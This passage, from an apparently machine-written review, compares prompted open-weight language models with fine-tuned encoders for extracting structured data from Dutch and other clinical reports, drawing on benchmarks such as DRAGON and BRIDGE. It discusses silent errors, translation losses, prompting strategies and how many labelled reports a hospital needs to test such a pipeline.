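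Llama 3.3 scored 0.976 on pancreatic tumour size, so most of its answers must have been right or nearly right. But a model would get the same score on tumours of about 20 mm if it copied 92% of the sizes exactly and halved the other 8%. These errors would be silent and could badly affect a study of tumour growth. A hospital checking such a field should count how many values are exactly right.

The classification results varied much more. Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.978 when counting suspicious lesions in prostate MRI reports, but only 0.669 when counting significant cancers in prostate pathology reports, where RoBERTa reached 0.861. Both tasks involve counting lesions above a certain grade, so it's hard to predict from a task's description how well a model will do. Some of the low scores may come from the labels, since human readers often disagreed on a few tasks, such as deciding whether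 a cancer had started in the lung.

RoBERTa did poorly where one answer was far more common than another. On whether a pathology sample came from a biopsy, a resection or an excision, its kappa was 0.428, compared with 0.842 for Llama. Bosma and colleagues think this is because RoBERTa was trained on few examples of the rarer answers. A prompted model doesn't learn from those examples, so it avoids this problem. The general models may, however, have scored lower on yes-or-no tasks because their prompts allowed only "True" or "False", and AUC is usually higher for a tool that can rank reports by probability.

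### Marking words in the text

None of the general models exceeded an F1 of 0.47 on any of the four named-entity recognition tasks, where a model must find the words in a text that belong to a category, such as people's names, dates or medical terms. On anonymisation, which requires marking everything that could identify the patient, Llama 3.3 scored 0.028 and RoBERTa 0.816.

Scores that low suggest a problem with the output format as well as with the reading. DRAGON requires a label for every token in the report, in order, and most tokens belong to no category. An encoder naturally produces one label per token, but a general model is poorly suited to writing long lists in which almost every label is "no category". The team therefore asked for a list of phrases, such as "Jan Jansen" with the category for persons, and converted it into token labels afterwards. This conversion can fail even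 if the model has read the report correctly. If the model corrects the spelling of a name, for example, an exact search of the report won't find it.

Builtjes and colleagues think the conversion probably introduced errors, and they cite other work in which general models removed identifying details well when the output format suited them. They didn't measure how much of the failure came from the format, so the low scores are weak evidence that these models can't recognise a name. The scores are still a good reason not to use this pipeline for anonymisation, where one missed name can expose a patient.

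### When the instruction leaves out the rule

Llama 3.3 also did much worse than RoBERTa at identifying skin pathology reports that researchers had marked for exclusion from a dataset. The models were asked whether a report met exclusion criteria, "such as" being incomplete or having an incomplete diagnosis, in a prompt that wrongly described the texts as radiology reports. Llama's AUC was 0.500, and the best of the other general models reached 0.686. RoBERTa, trained on 531 labelled reports, reached 0.996.

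RoBERTa could hardly have done so well unless the people who labelled the reports had followed a consistent rule. But the prompt gave only two vague examples instead of that rule, so a new research assistant given the same sentence would probably have done badly too. Someone could study the labelled reports and write the rule out, or add a few of them to the prompt as examples. Builtjes and colleagues tried neither, because they wanted to test every model with instructions alone. If a hospital's staff have always answered a question by feel, they need to write down a definition before any general model can attempt it.

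### The model that could not be scored

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the nine, consistently failed to produce valid JSON, so the team could not score it meaningfully. A hospital using llm_extractinator would still have seen a complete table, because the program stores a placeholder after the last failed attempt. Nearly every row would have been flagged, so staff would soon have realised that the model wasn't working.

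But the placeholder can be a random value instead of an empty one. If someone copied random placeholders into a research database without the flags, unusable outputs would become hard-to-detect errors, because a random "True" for a kidney abnormality looks the same as a real one. The benchmark scored placeholders along with real answers, so the other models' scores also reflect both misread reports and any format failures.

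Builtjes and colleagues describe the output of both Gemma 2 2B and the slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B as nonsensical. Llama 3.2 3B was also the small model in the Calgary comparison by Martin and colleagues, where it flagged far too many conditions. A hospital would notice nonsensical output like Gemma's within minutes, but finding Llama's excess flags in Calgary required a chart review. The 14-billion-parameter models run on a consumer graphics card, so there is little reason to risk either failure with a smaller model.

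### Translating the reports first

Builtjes and colleagues had three of the models translate each Dutch report into English before answering, and all three did worse, even though open-weight models learn mostly from English text. Phi-4's score fell from 0.751 to 0.533, Mistral-Nemo's from 0.688 to 0.573 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.588 to 0.337.

The team attributes the losses to translation errors and lost clinical nuance. This is probably true, but it can't explain all the losses, because some of the largest were in numbers, which don't need translating. Phi-4's score for prostate volume fell from 0.997 to 0.392, and the six number tasks account for over 40% of its total loss. The model may have skipped or cut short parts of the reports as it translated them.

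The set-up also put the translated reports at a disadvantage. Some tasks require marking the exact Dutch words, which translation removes, though these tasks account for only about 15% of Phi-4's drop in performance. The team also used the same task descriptions for both versions. The description for identifying which organ a tissue sample came from mentions that the answer usually appears near the start of the report as "aard materiaal" (nature of the material), a phrase the English version probably doesn't contain. Phi-4's kappa on this task fell from 0.697 to 0.471.

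Translation reduces accuracy much less when the translator is better. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026) used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to extract information from 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic. For most fields, the model was about as accurate with its own English translations as with the Dutch originals. With translations from OPUS-MT, a dedicated translation model, accuracy was lower on half of the fields. One of the researchers rated 50 translated reports and judged 94% of Llama's translations good, compared with 26% of OPUS-MT's.

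Even Llama often mistranslated "splinterinfarcten", a Dutch term for small, streak-like areas of dead tissue, often in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. It translated the term as "small infarct", which leaves out the shape that distinguishes these infarcts from others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each possible answer, fell from 66% to 37%. The field had three possible answers (present, absent and missing), so giving the same answer every time would have scored 33%.

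The researchers then added an instruction to translate the word as "splinter infarct", and balanced accuracy rose to 65%. The fix was easy once they knew about the problem, but "small infarct" is correct English, so a reader who saw only the translation would not suspect a mistake. Since the original Dutch texts gave results at least as reliable, translating first mainly adds a step that can go wrong.

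### Dutch results from 2026

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most now have successors. Meta, Google and Alibaba released Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in the spring of 2025, and newer models have followed. Some smaller models now also perform about as well as larger ones. *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer* (2025) describes Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, as comparable in performance to Llama 3.3 70B while needing far less computing power.

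Published hospital studies lag behind these releases. The Dutch results from 2026 still come from Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so they mainly show what better prompts and a few examples can do for older models.

*Designing UNICORN* (Stegeman, Philipp and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of medical images and text with eight language tasks that closely resemble tasks in DRAGON. The baseline for these tasks is Phi-4 with up to 48 labelled examples per task. It had an AUC of 0.91 on kidney abnormalities and 0.86 on lung nodules, hardly better than the 0.905 and 0.834 it reached on DRAGON from instructions alone. On hip arthritis its kappa was only 0.29, compared with 0.649 on DRAGON. The drop can't be attributed to the examples, because the test reports and the rest of the pipeline also differ, but it shows how much one model's results can vary on nominally the same task.

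The baseline's F1 on anonymisation was 0.48. This is not necessarily an improvement on Phi-4's earlier 0.169, because UNICORN gives more weight to common categories while DRAGON weights all categories equally. No competing team beat the baseline's overall language score of 0.629. The best entry scored 0.622, according to the UNICORN challenge's *Challenge results*.

Examples helped much more in the brain MRI study, where Mouheb and colleagues added three labelled reports to each prompt. Choosing the three that shared the most words with the report in question raised accuracy on the number of infarcts from 66% to 81% and balanced accuracy on splinter infarcts from 66% to 86%. This method requires a collection of labelled reports to search, and theirs contained over 400. But a fixed set of three, chosen to cover common and rare findings, did nearly as well, with 76% and 80%. Three random reports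 gave no significant improvement overall.

The examples also reduced the number of empty replies, which a format check would miss because every reply in the study was valid JSON. The prompt allowed an empty reply if the text was not a radiology report, but the model sometimes gave one for real reports. Without examples, about 13 in 470 replies were empty, and with three similar examples, about two were. Most of the remaining errors were silent, and the most common was to confuse "absent" (the report rules out a finding) with "missing" (the report doesn't mention it). A patient may have microbleeds that the report doesn't mention, so a study that counts them as absent could underestimate how common they are.

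Better instructions can also help when the prompt contains no examples. Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, used Qwen 2.5 14B to find 16 signs and symptoms in Dutch emergency department reports on patients with abdominal pain. Doctors often wrote "N+ V−" for a patient with nausea but no vomiting. On the 100 labelled reports used to develop the prompts, the model at first found 67% of the patients with nausea. After the team explained the abbreviation in the prompt and made a few smaller changes, it found 94%.

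On 236 other reports, the improved prompts raised average accuracy across all 16 fields from 0.910 to 0.929, while two emergency doctors scored 0.961 and 0.951. When a program used these fields to predict appendicitis, this small gain raised its AUC from 0.871 to 0.911, close to the 0.917 and 0.924 it reached with the doctors' answers, although this test included only 68 patients.

The model sometimes copied an accurate description from the report instead of choosing one of the permitted answers. Schipper and colleagues removed these descriptions automatically and recorded the field as "not reported", because nobody in a busy emergency department would have time to correct them by hand. Their accuracy figures include the resulting errors. But as with the "Unspecified" entries in the myeloma study, a deleted answer looks the same as a symptom the doctor never mentioned.

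## Fifteen models at three European hospitals: how close they come to expert readers

Builtjes and colleagues compared general models with a trained encoder on DRAGON. A hospital whose staff still read reports by hand also needs to know how the models compare with those staff. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England and the Masaryk Memorial Cancer Institute in the Czech Republic.

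The team tested 15 open-weight models on about 4,000 reports, covering six uses. Five involved pathology reports on melanoma, sarcoma, soft-tissue tumours, liver tumours and bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The sixth involved brain MRI reports from a memory clinic. The soft-tissue reports came in an English and a Dutch set, making seven sets. The team prompted each model in six ways on each set, for a total of 15 × 6 × 7 = 630 experiments.

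On average, the best models agreed with the reference standard about as well as two human readers agreed with each other, but the models did much worse than the readers on some fields. The team also chose the best models and prompts using the same reports on which it scored them.

### Why a second reader is the right comparison

Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, averaged 0.81 across 15 fields in the melanoma reports. Two people who labelled 120 of the same reports had an average agreement of only 0.76. When two careful readers disagree about a report, no model can match them both, so their agreement gives a rough idea of how high a score is realistic.

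But a model that scores above the readers' agreement isn't necessarily better than the readers. Suppose two readers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. An equally accurate model would score 90% against the correct answers and seem to beat them by eight points. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives a real example in which an automatic grader and four people rated the same images. The grader's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with the majority view.

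The sarcoma scores have this problem, because three clinicians read every report and the models were scored against their merged answers. In the other sets with a human comparison, a second person read only 50 to 120 reports, so most of the reference standard comes from one reader. That makes the comparison fairer, since the reader's mistakes count against the model.

The readers were also less expert than the paper's phrase "expert annotators" suggests. Clinical professionals labelled the sarcoma and English soft-tissue reports, but medical and PhD students labelled most of the others.

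### What the averages hide

| Reports | Best model | Model's average | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (Dutch) | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (English) | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (Dutch) | DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Brain MRI (Dutch) | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Sarcoma (Czech) | DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
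| Liver metastases (Dutch) | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.89 | Not available |
| Liver tumours (Dutch) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | Not available |

The two highest scores come from the sets without a human comparison, so it's hard to tell whether the models did unusually well there or the questions were easy. For the other five sets, the averages are within 0.05 of the readers' agreement, but the scores for individual fields are much further from it.

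| Field | Model | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: thickness of the tumour | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Melanoma: spread to the sentinel lymph node | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Melanoma: more than one primary tumour | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Melanoma: whether the report revises an earlier one | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Sarcoma: growth into blood vessels | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Sarcoma: necrosis (dead tissue) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Sarcoma: growth into the fascia | 0.44 | 0.64 |
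| Brain MRI: number of cerebellar infarcts | 0.65 | 0.83 |

On sarcoma, DeepSeek R1's average is only 0.02 below the readers' because its good results on blood vessels and cell division offset its poor ones on necrosis and fascia. A researcher who needs to know about necrosis, which pathologists use to grade sarcomas, would still get poor results.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures, and Spaanderman and colleagues do so. The interval for the readers' 0.59 on revised reports is wide, from 0.43 to 0.77, because so few reports had a second reader. Even so, the intervals for the model and the readers don't overlap on either revisions or necrosis, so chance probably doesn't explain either shortfall.

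The prompt may explain the poor result on revisions. The paper's worked example gives "Not specified" as the right answer for a report with no sign of revision. The reference standard seems to contain only "Yes" and "No", so a model that followed the example would be wrong about almost every such report. Most fields with fixed answers were scored by balanced accuracy, on which a model that always answered "No" would have got 0.50.

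That example also breaks its own schema, for instance by giving "Excision" as the specimen type when the permitted values don't include it. The printed sarcoma example is worse, because its reasoning concludes that necrosis is absent and the tumour measures 160 mm, but its final answer lists necrosis as present and the size as 75 mm. The two parts disagree on six of the seven fields and probably belong to different reports. This may be only a mistake in the printed version, but if the models saw the same example, it can't have helped them identify necrosis.

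An acceptable score on a single field can also hide a complete failure on one of the possible answers. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.67 on splinter infarcts, the term that Llama mistranslated in Mouheb and colleagues' study, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.67. With three possible answers, a model gets that result when it is right about two of them every time and never about the third.

Free-text fields, such as the type of disease, raise the averages. The team scored them with software that converts each phrase into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" score 0.96 on this measure, and "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck" score 0.77. Spaanderman and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend fixed categories where negation matters. Without the three fields scored by similarity, DeepSeek R1's average on the Dutch soft-tissue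 reports falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the readers' agreement falls from 0.68 to 0.57. The model still compares well with the readers, but both of the lower scores are weak for a research database.

### Whether larger or medical models do better

With the best prompting method for each model, large models (over 150 billion parameters) averaged 0.78, medium ones 0.77 and small ones (4 to 40 billion) 0.77. Only the tiny models, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, were clearly worse, at 0.57. Mistral Small ranked first when the team combined the rankings from all the sets.

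Part of the reason may be that the large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Llama 4 Maverick has 402 billion but uses 17 billion at a time, fewer than Mistral Small uses.

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, seem to contradict this finding. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, with text from health records, case reports and online consultations, and concluded that larger models consistently outperform smaller ones. Their scores, out of 100 and with instructions alone, show where size matters:

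| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 30 billion | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 12.7 |

Going from 1 billion to about 30 billion parameters more than triples the score, but going from there to 671 billion adds only about two points. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about the sizes most hospitals would consider. (The scores are low for every model partly because BRIDGE includes summarising and assigning billing codes, which are harder to get exactly right than filling in a field.)

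*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found the same pattern with 1,664 questions about breast cancer patients. DeepSeek models with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters answered 50.4%, 92.7% and 94.8% correctly. But Llama 3.1 70B did significantly better than Gemma 3 27B, so we can't assume that every model with around 30 billion parameters is good enough.

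Medical models are general models with extra training on medical text. The three that Spaanderman and colleagues tested averaged 0.73, below every group of general models except the tiny ones. This is weak evidence against medical training, because two of the three build on Llama 3, which was old by the time of the study.

BRIDGE allows a better comparison because it includes medical and general models of the same family. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.2, against 29.0 for the ordinary version. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 41.0, against 41.6 for Qwen2.5 72B, the model it was built on. MedGemma 27B scored 40.8, against 39.9 for Gemma 3 27B, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Wu and colleagues added five examples to the prompt, MedGemma ranked in the top five of all 95 models. In *MLB* (2026), another clinical benchmark, a general model, Kimi-K2-Instruct,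 had the highest overall score.

Wu and colleagues blame outdated base models and training on exam questions and journal articles, which are very different from hospital notes. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) supports the second explanation, since a modest share of clinical text in the training data produced most of the gains on tasks based on health records. Some medical models also follow instructions poorly. OpenBioLLM 8B's score rose from 14.2 to 33.1 when it was given five examples, which suggests that it had often failed to produce the kind of answer required.

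BRIDGE also casts doubt on Spaanderman and colleagues' conclusion that differences between languages probably come from the datasets and not from the models. They compared English and Dutch reports on different patients. BRIDGE includes an English test of clinical reasoning and its full Russian translation, and every model did better on the English version.

### Six ways of prompting

The table shows how often each strategy gave the best result across the 105 combinations of 15 models and seven sets. It also shows the average gain over zero-shot prompting and the average time per report where the paper gives it.

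| Strategy | What the model receives | Times best | Gain | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Instructions only | 6 | – | – |
| One-shot | Instructions and one worked example | 13 | 6.5% | – |
| Few-shot | Instructions and three worked examples | 28 | 5.1% | 4.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | Three examples with the reasoning written out | 10 | 8.2% | – |
| Self-consistency | The chain-of-thought prompt several times, keeping the most common or most typical answer | 11 | 6.1% | 15.9 |
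| Prompt graph | A series of smaller questions that depend on earlier answers | 37 | 12.7% | 37.6 |

To build a prompt graph, someone has to work out by hand which questions depend on which. Based on the team's definitions of the melanoma fields, the graph could run as follows.

1. Ask whether the report describes a primary melanoma.
2. If it does, ask whether there is more than one. Ask also whether the report describes cell division and, only if so, for the count.
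3. If it doesn't, ask what kind of specimen it is. If the specimen includes a sentinel lymph node, ask whether the cancer has spread there.
4. If it has, ask for the size of the deposit.

The model is given the earlier conversation at each step, and it never has to give the size of a deposit that doesn't exist. This could help with the tendency Agrawal and colleagues saw in GPT-3 to give an answer where there was none. But a mistake at step 1 sends the model down the wrong branch.

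The table probably overstates the gains a hospital could expect, because it seems to cover only the combinations in which a strategy came out best, and a hospital can't know in advance which strategy will. The paper's abstract also gives 13% for few-shot prompting, while its results give 5.1%. The choice of strategy explained 31% to 35% of the variation in scores on the liver tumour and brain MRI reports, but no more than 2% on the other five sets.

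Few-shot prompting is a sensible place to start because it is much faster than a prompt graph. At the average times in the table, processing 10,000 reports one at a time would take 12.5 hours with few-shot prompting and more than four days with a prompt graph.

BRIDGE gives stronger evidence that examples help. Adding five examples improved 91 of the 95 models, 64 of them by more than 20%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning improved only 11. Its reasoning prompts contained no examples, whereas Spaanderman and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts contained three, so the gains on the Dutch, English and Czech reports may have come from the examples and not from the reasoning.

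### The labels behind a study without training

Nobody trained a model in this study, but the team used labelled reports for much more than the final scores.

The worked examples were labelled reports chosen at random. The paper doesn't mention removing them from the reports used for scoring, but any overlap would matter little because three examples make up less than 4% of even the smallest set, which has 80 reports.

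For the liver tumours, the team also used the first labels to write the prompt, found gaps and ambiguities in those labels while using it, and then corrected them. This helps produce clear definitions, but it also brings the prompt and the reference standard closer together. Gemma's 0.95 on those reports may partly reflect this, and a new hospital whose labels had not gone through the same process should expect a lower score.

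The way the team chose the best set-up is a bigger concern. For each set of reports, the team ranked 90 combinations of model and prompting strategy and gave the top combination's score on those same reports. The methods section describes no separate reports for testing. The top score in such a ranking is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate how well the combination would do on new reports.

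A rough calculation shows how much luck could raise the best score. The confidence interval for the best sarcoma score runs from 0.73 to 0.79, which implies a standard error of about 0.015. If all 90 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or nearly 0.04. The true effect must be smaller, because the combinations all read the same reports and often make the same mistakes. On the 1,252 melanoma reports, the same calculation gives just over 0.01, so Mistral Small's lead of 0.05 over the readers is too large for luck of this kind to explain. The leads of 0.03 and 0.02 on the soft-tissue tumours could well be luck.

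Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking all their examples from outside the test set and using simple instructions not tuned for each task. A hospital can treat its choice of model as Weng and colleagues treated their prompt, by keeping the reports it uses to choose out of the test set. Spaanderman and colleagues recommend having a small set of good labels, ideally checked by several experts, before trying a few models and prompts.

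## Neuroradiology reports: when a hospital still needs labels

It is hard to know how few labelled reports a hospital needs. *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted Llama and Mistral models with small encoders adapted to brain MRI reports from two London hospitals, and counts the labels each approach needed. With only six labelled examples in its prompt, the best prompted model was about as accurate as the encoders, but the team needed another 1,264 labelled reports to establish that.

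### Adapting small models to local reports

The models had to decide whether a report described a normal or an abnormal brain. The boundary is not obvious. For example, mild damage to the small blood vessels counted as normal, and brain shrinkage counted as abnormal only if it exceeded what the patient's age would explain. Two experienced neuroradiologists spent six months labelling 2,724 reports from King's College Hospital and 283 from Guy's and St Thomas'. They initially agreed on 94.9% of the reports, and a third neuroradiologist settled the rest.

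The team took eight published encoders and trained each in two stages.

1. In the adaptation stage, the encoder filled in hidden words in up to 194,467 unlabelled reports from the two hospitals. This took a median of 33 hours on one graphics processor.
2. In the fine-tuning stage, the encoder learned to separate normal from abnormal using 1,743 labelled reports from King's. This took about ten minutes.

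Six open-weight general models instead received a prompt containing a short version of the labelling criteria, six example reports (the most that would fit) with the reasoning written out, and a request for JSON.

The table gives balanced accuracy on reports that the team kept out of training. The encoder scores are averages over all eight.

| Model | King's | Guy's and St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|
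| Encoders without adaptation | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| Encoders adapted to King's reports | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Encoders adapted to both hospitals' reports | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.0 70B, prompted | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.0 8B, prompted | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 93.6% | 86.5% |
| Simple classifier that counts words | 92.6% | 92.3% |

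Adaptation clearly helped the encoders, especially at the hospital that had supplied no training labels. It probably taught them the style of London neuroradiology reports. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that training on between 5,600 and 12,300 local reports helps as much as training on the 4.42 million American radiology reports used for RadBERT, a specialist encoder. After adaptation, the choice among the eight starting encoders no longer mattered.

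The encoders' lead over Llama 3.0 70B is much less certain. They were ahead only at Guy's and St Thomas', by 1.5 points, or about four of the 283 reports, which is well within the margin of error. They had also trained on 85,741 unlabelled reports from that hospital, and Llama had not. If the lead is real, it probably also reflects the encoders' 1,743 labelled reports, which include far more borderline cases than Llama's six examples could. The encoders' practical advantage is clearer, since each ran on one graphics processor and Llama needed eight.

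The task may also have been fairly easy. At Guy's and St Thomas', the classifier that only counts words beat four of the six general models.

### How much the wording matters

Agarwal and colleagues refined the prompt using Mistral 7B, which raised that model's balanced accuracy on the validation reports from 86.4% to 94.9%. With the final prompt, Llama 3.0 70B reached 96.6%, but minor changes in phrasing lowered this by up to 2.3 points. A 2.3-point drop means about ten more mistakes in the 436 validation reports, or around 230 in a database of 10,000. They consider this enough to affect reliability in practice.

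Older models could be much more sensitive to the prompt. In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 whether patients with epilepsy had been free of seizures. Four prompts gave accuracies from 50% to 74%. The worst prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the best gave the note's date in a simulated exchange before the note itself. Adding eight worked examples to the best prompt made it significantly worse.

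Such effects are hard to predict by reading a prompt, so a test result applies only to the exact wording and model that produced it. A hospital that edits the prompt or installs a newer model has to run the test again, which takes only computing time if the hospital has kept its labelled notes.

### Six examples and 1,264 reports

The King's and St Thomas' labels fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Labelled reports | Encoder | Prompted model |
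|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,743 | Needed | Not needed, apart from six examples |
| Validation, while developing the model or prompt | 436 | Needed | Needed |
| Final test at King's | 545 | Needed | Needed |
| Final test at Guy's and St Thomas' | 283 | Needed | Needed |

Prompting therefore saved a little under 60% of the labelling. The true saving may be smaller, because the methods section describes refining the prompt on training reports.

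Ojemann and colleagues needed labels because most of their prompts produced long answers that a program couldn't read directly. For each experiment, they labelled 600 of these answers by hand, then trained and tested an encoder to sort them into "yes", "no" and "unclear". A fixed answer schema would make this step unnecessary, but it wouldn't reduce the number of notes needed for testing.

### How many labels a test takes

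Suppose a hospital expects its pipeline to find 95% of the patients with a disease and wants to measure this recall to within 3 percentage points. Only true cases count towards recall. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected recall, d is the margin, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.03, n is about 203. (The formula is slightly optimistic. If the pipeline found 193 of 203 cases, a more careful calculation would put its recall between 91% and 97%.)

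The number of notes someone has to read depends on how common the disease is. The times below assume three hours per 100 notes, the pace of Weng and colleagues' annotator on radiology reports.

| Share of notes with the disease | Notes needed for 203 cases | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 41%, as for abnormal scans at King's | 500 | 15 hours |
| 10% | 2,030 | 61 hours |
| 2% | 10,150 | 305 hours |
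| 0.5% | 40,600 | 1,218 hours |

By this standard, the King's test was about the right size, since its 545 reports included about 223 abnormal ones. But it would have been far too small for a rare disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, the 100 test cases that Jin and colleagues recommend would include about two of them. Accepting a margin of 5 points instead of 3 lowers the requirement to 73 patients with the disease, but finding them would still mean reading about 3,650 notes.

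Agarwal and colleagues had this problem with a second task, recognising seven kinds of abnormality. Several adapted encoders had a balanced accuracy above 99% on acute stroke, but the 137 test reports included only about five strokes.

### Reading the notes most likely to matter

Few hospitals can spend 300 hours testing one field. An alternative is enriched sampling, which means choosing more notes that are likely to describe the disease. This saves a lot of reading but distorts some of the scores.

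If 200 of a hospital's 10,000 notes describe the disease, and the pipeline finds 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 190 true cases and 490 false ones. Its precision is 190/680, or 28%. On an enriched test set of 200 cases and 200 other notes, it would flag 190 true cases and only 10 false ones, a precision of 95%. Its F1 would be 0.95 on the enriched set and 0.43 on the hospital's real notes.

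The hospital can easily correct this distortion if it knows how it drew the sample. The 200 other notes represent 9,800, so each should count 49 times, and the 10 false alarms then count as 490.

Recall is harder to correct, because someone has to find the 200 cases without reading all 10,000 notes. A search for the disease's name might find 150, which will tend to be the clearest cases. If the pipeline finds all 150 but only 40 of the 50 that the search missed, its recall will appear to be 100% when it is really 95%. Filtering by diagnosis code has the same weakness, since Seinen and colleagues found that many conditions in the notes have no matching code.

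Choosing only notes that the pipeline has flagged is even worse, because that sample can show how many flags are wrong but contains no missed cases. To look for those, staff must also read a random sample of the notes that the pipeline did not flag.

### What 300 clean checks can prove

Suppose staff read 300 of those unflagged notes and find no missed cases. They can then be 95% confident that missed cases make up no more than about 1% of the unflagged notes. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it were 0.5%, more than one such check in five would still find no missed cases. When a check finds none, dividing 3 by the number of notes read gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate.

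An error rate of 1% can be serious when the disease is rare. In the example, the pipeline leaves 9,320 notes unflagged, so a 1% error rate would mean 93 missed cases. Since the pipeline found 190 cases, its recall could be between 67% and 100%. Staff would need about 1,300 clean notes to rule out recall below 90%. The notes must also be a random sample of everything the pipeline will process, because 300 clean notes from one clinic are weak evidence about its performance on a ward with a different template.

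A properly drawn sample has a further use in research, because it can help correct a study's results for the pipeline's errors.

### The case for training a model

If a hospital must label over a thousand reports for testing anyway, labelling another thousand for training may be worthwhile. *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models fine-tuned on heart reports from Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. Both models were about 95% accurate across the fields tested, and their performance levelled off at around 1,000 training reports. The team lacked the hardware to evaluate a large general model, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning a small model beats prompting a large one.

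The average is again a poor measure of performance on rare fields. Only six of the 300 echocardiography test reports mentioned an artificial mitral valve. The models found four of them, so their recall could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Three other fields had no test cases.

Training did not prevent silent errors either. One report gave the heart's pumping function as 35% and mentioned 60–65% from an earlier scan. The model recorded the earlier value as the current one, which would make a failing heart look normal.

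Two studies that did include prompted models found that training a model worked much better than prompting one. Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2025), in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, used referrals from Chile's public waiting lists. One task was to decide whether a referral fell under a law that guarantees treatment within a set time. A fine-tuned Spanish clinical encoder had an F1 of 0.89, averaged over the two answers, while Llama 3 with five examples had 0.48. They recommend prompting only when a hospital has no labelled data.

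The encoder was trained on 1.7 million labelled referrals, although it did nearly as well with a small fraction of them. Without examples, Llama 2 scored 0.06 on a yes-or-no question, which suggests that it misunderstood the task or gave unreadable answers. The encoder's lead was much smaller when the models had to choose among 48 medical specialties, with an F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.49 for Llama 3.

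*Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* shows a similar pattern when stronger general models assign billing codes to radiology reports. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.11 with instructions alone and 0.58 with examples, while a group of five fine-tuned models reached 0.70. Billing codes follow administrative rules that a model can't infer from the report, much like the unstated exclusion criteria for DRAGON's skin reports.

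Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for training in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They trained Lang1, a model with 1 billion parameters, on web text and 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records. After fine-tuning on five tasks, Lang1 had an average AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.805 for a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. With instructions alone, DeepSeek R1, which is 671 times larger than Lang1, reached 0.725 and GPT-4o reached 0.595.

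These results are weak evidence about information extraction, because four of the five tasks were to predict something that the note doesn't contain, such as whether the patient would return within 30 days or the insurer would refuse to pay. A model has to learn such patterns from past patients. Labels for these tasks are also unusually easy to get, since the hospital already has a record of who came back. NYU had over 360,000 labelled discharge notes for training on readmission, and no clinician had to read them. Someone would have to read the notes to label tumour size or family history. The initial training of Lang1 cost about $180,000, which a large health system can afford but most single hospitals can't.

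### Discharge notes in 2026

*Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) compared trained encoders with newer general models, including GPT-5.2. The models had to find sentences in discharge notes that call for action after the patient goes home, such as a repeat blood test, and then sort them into seven categories. Of the 15,591 test sentences, 11% called for action.

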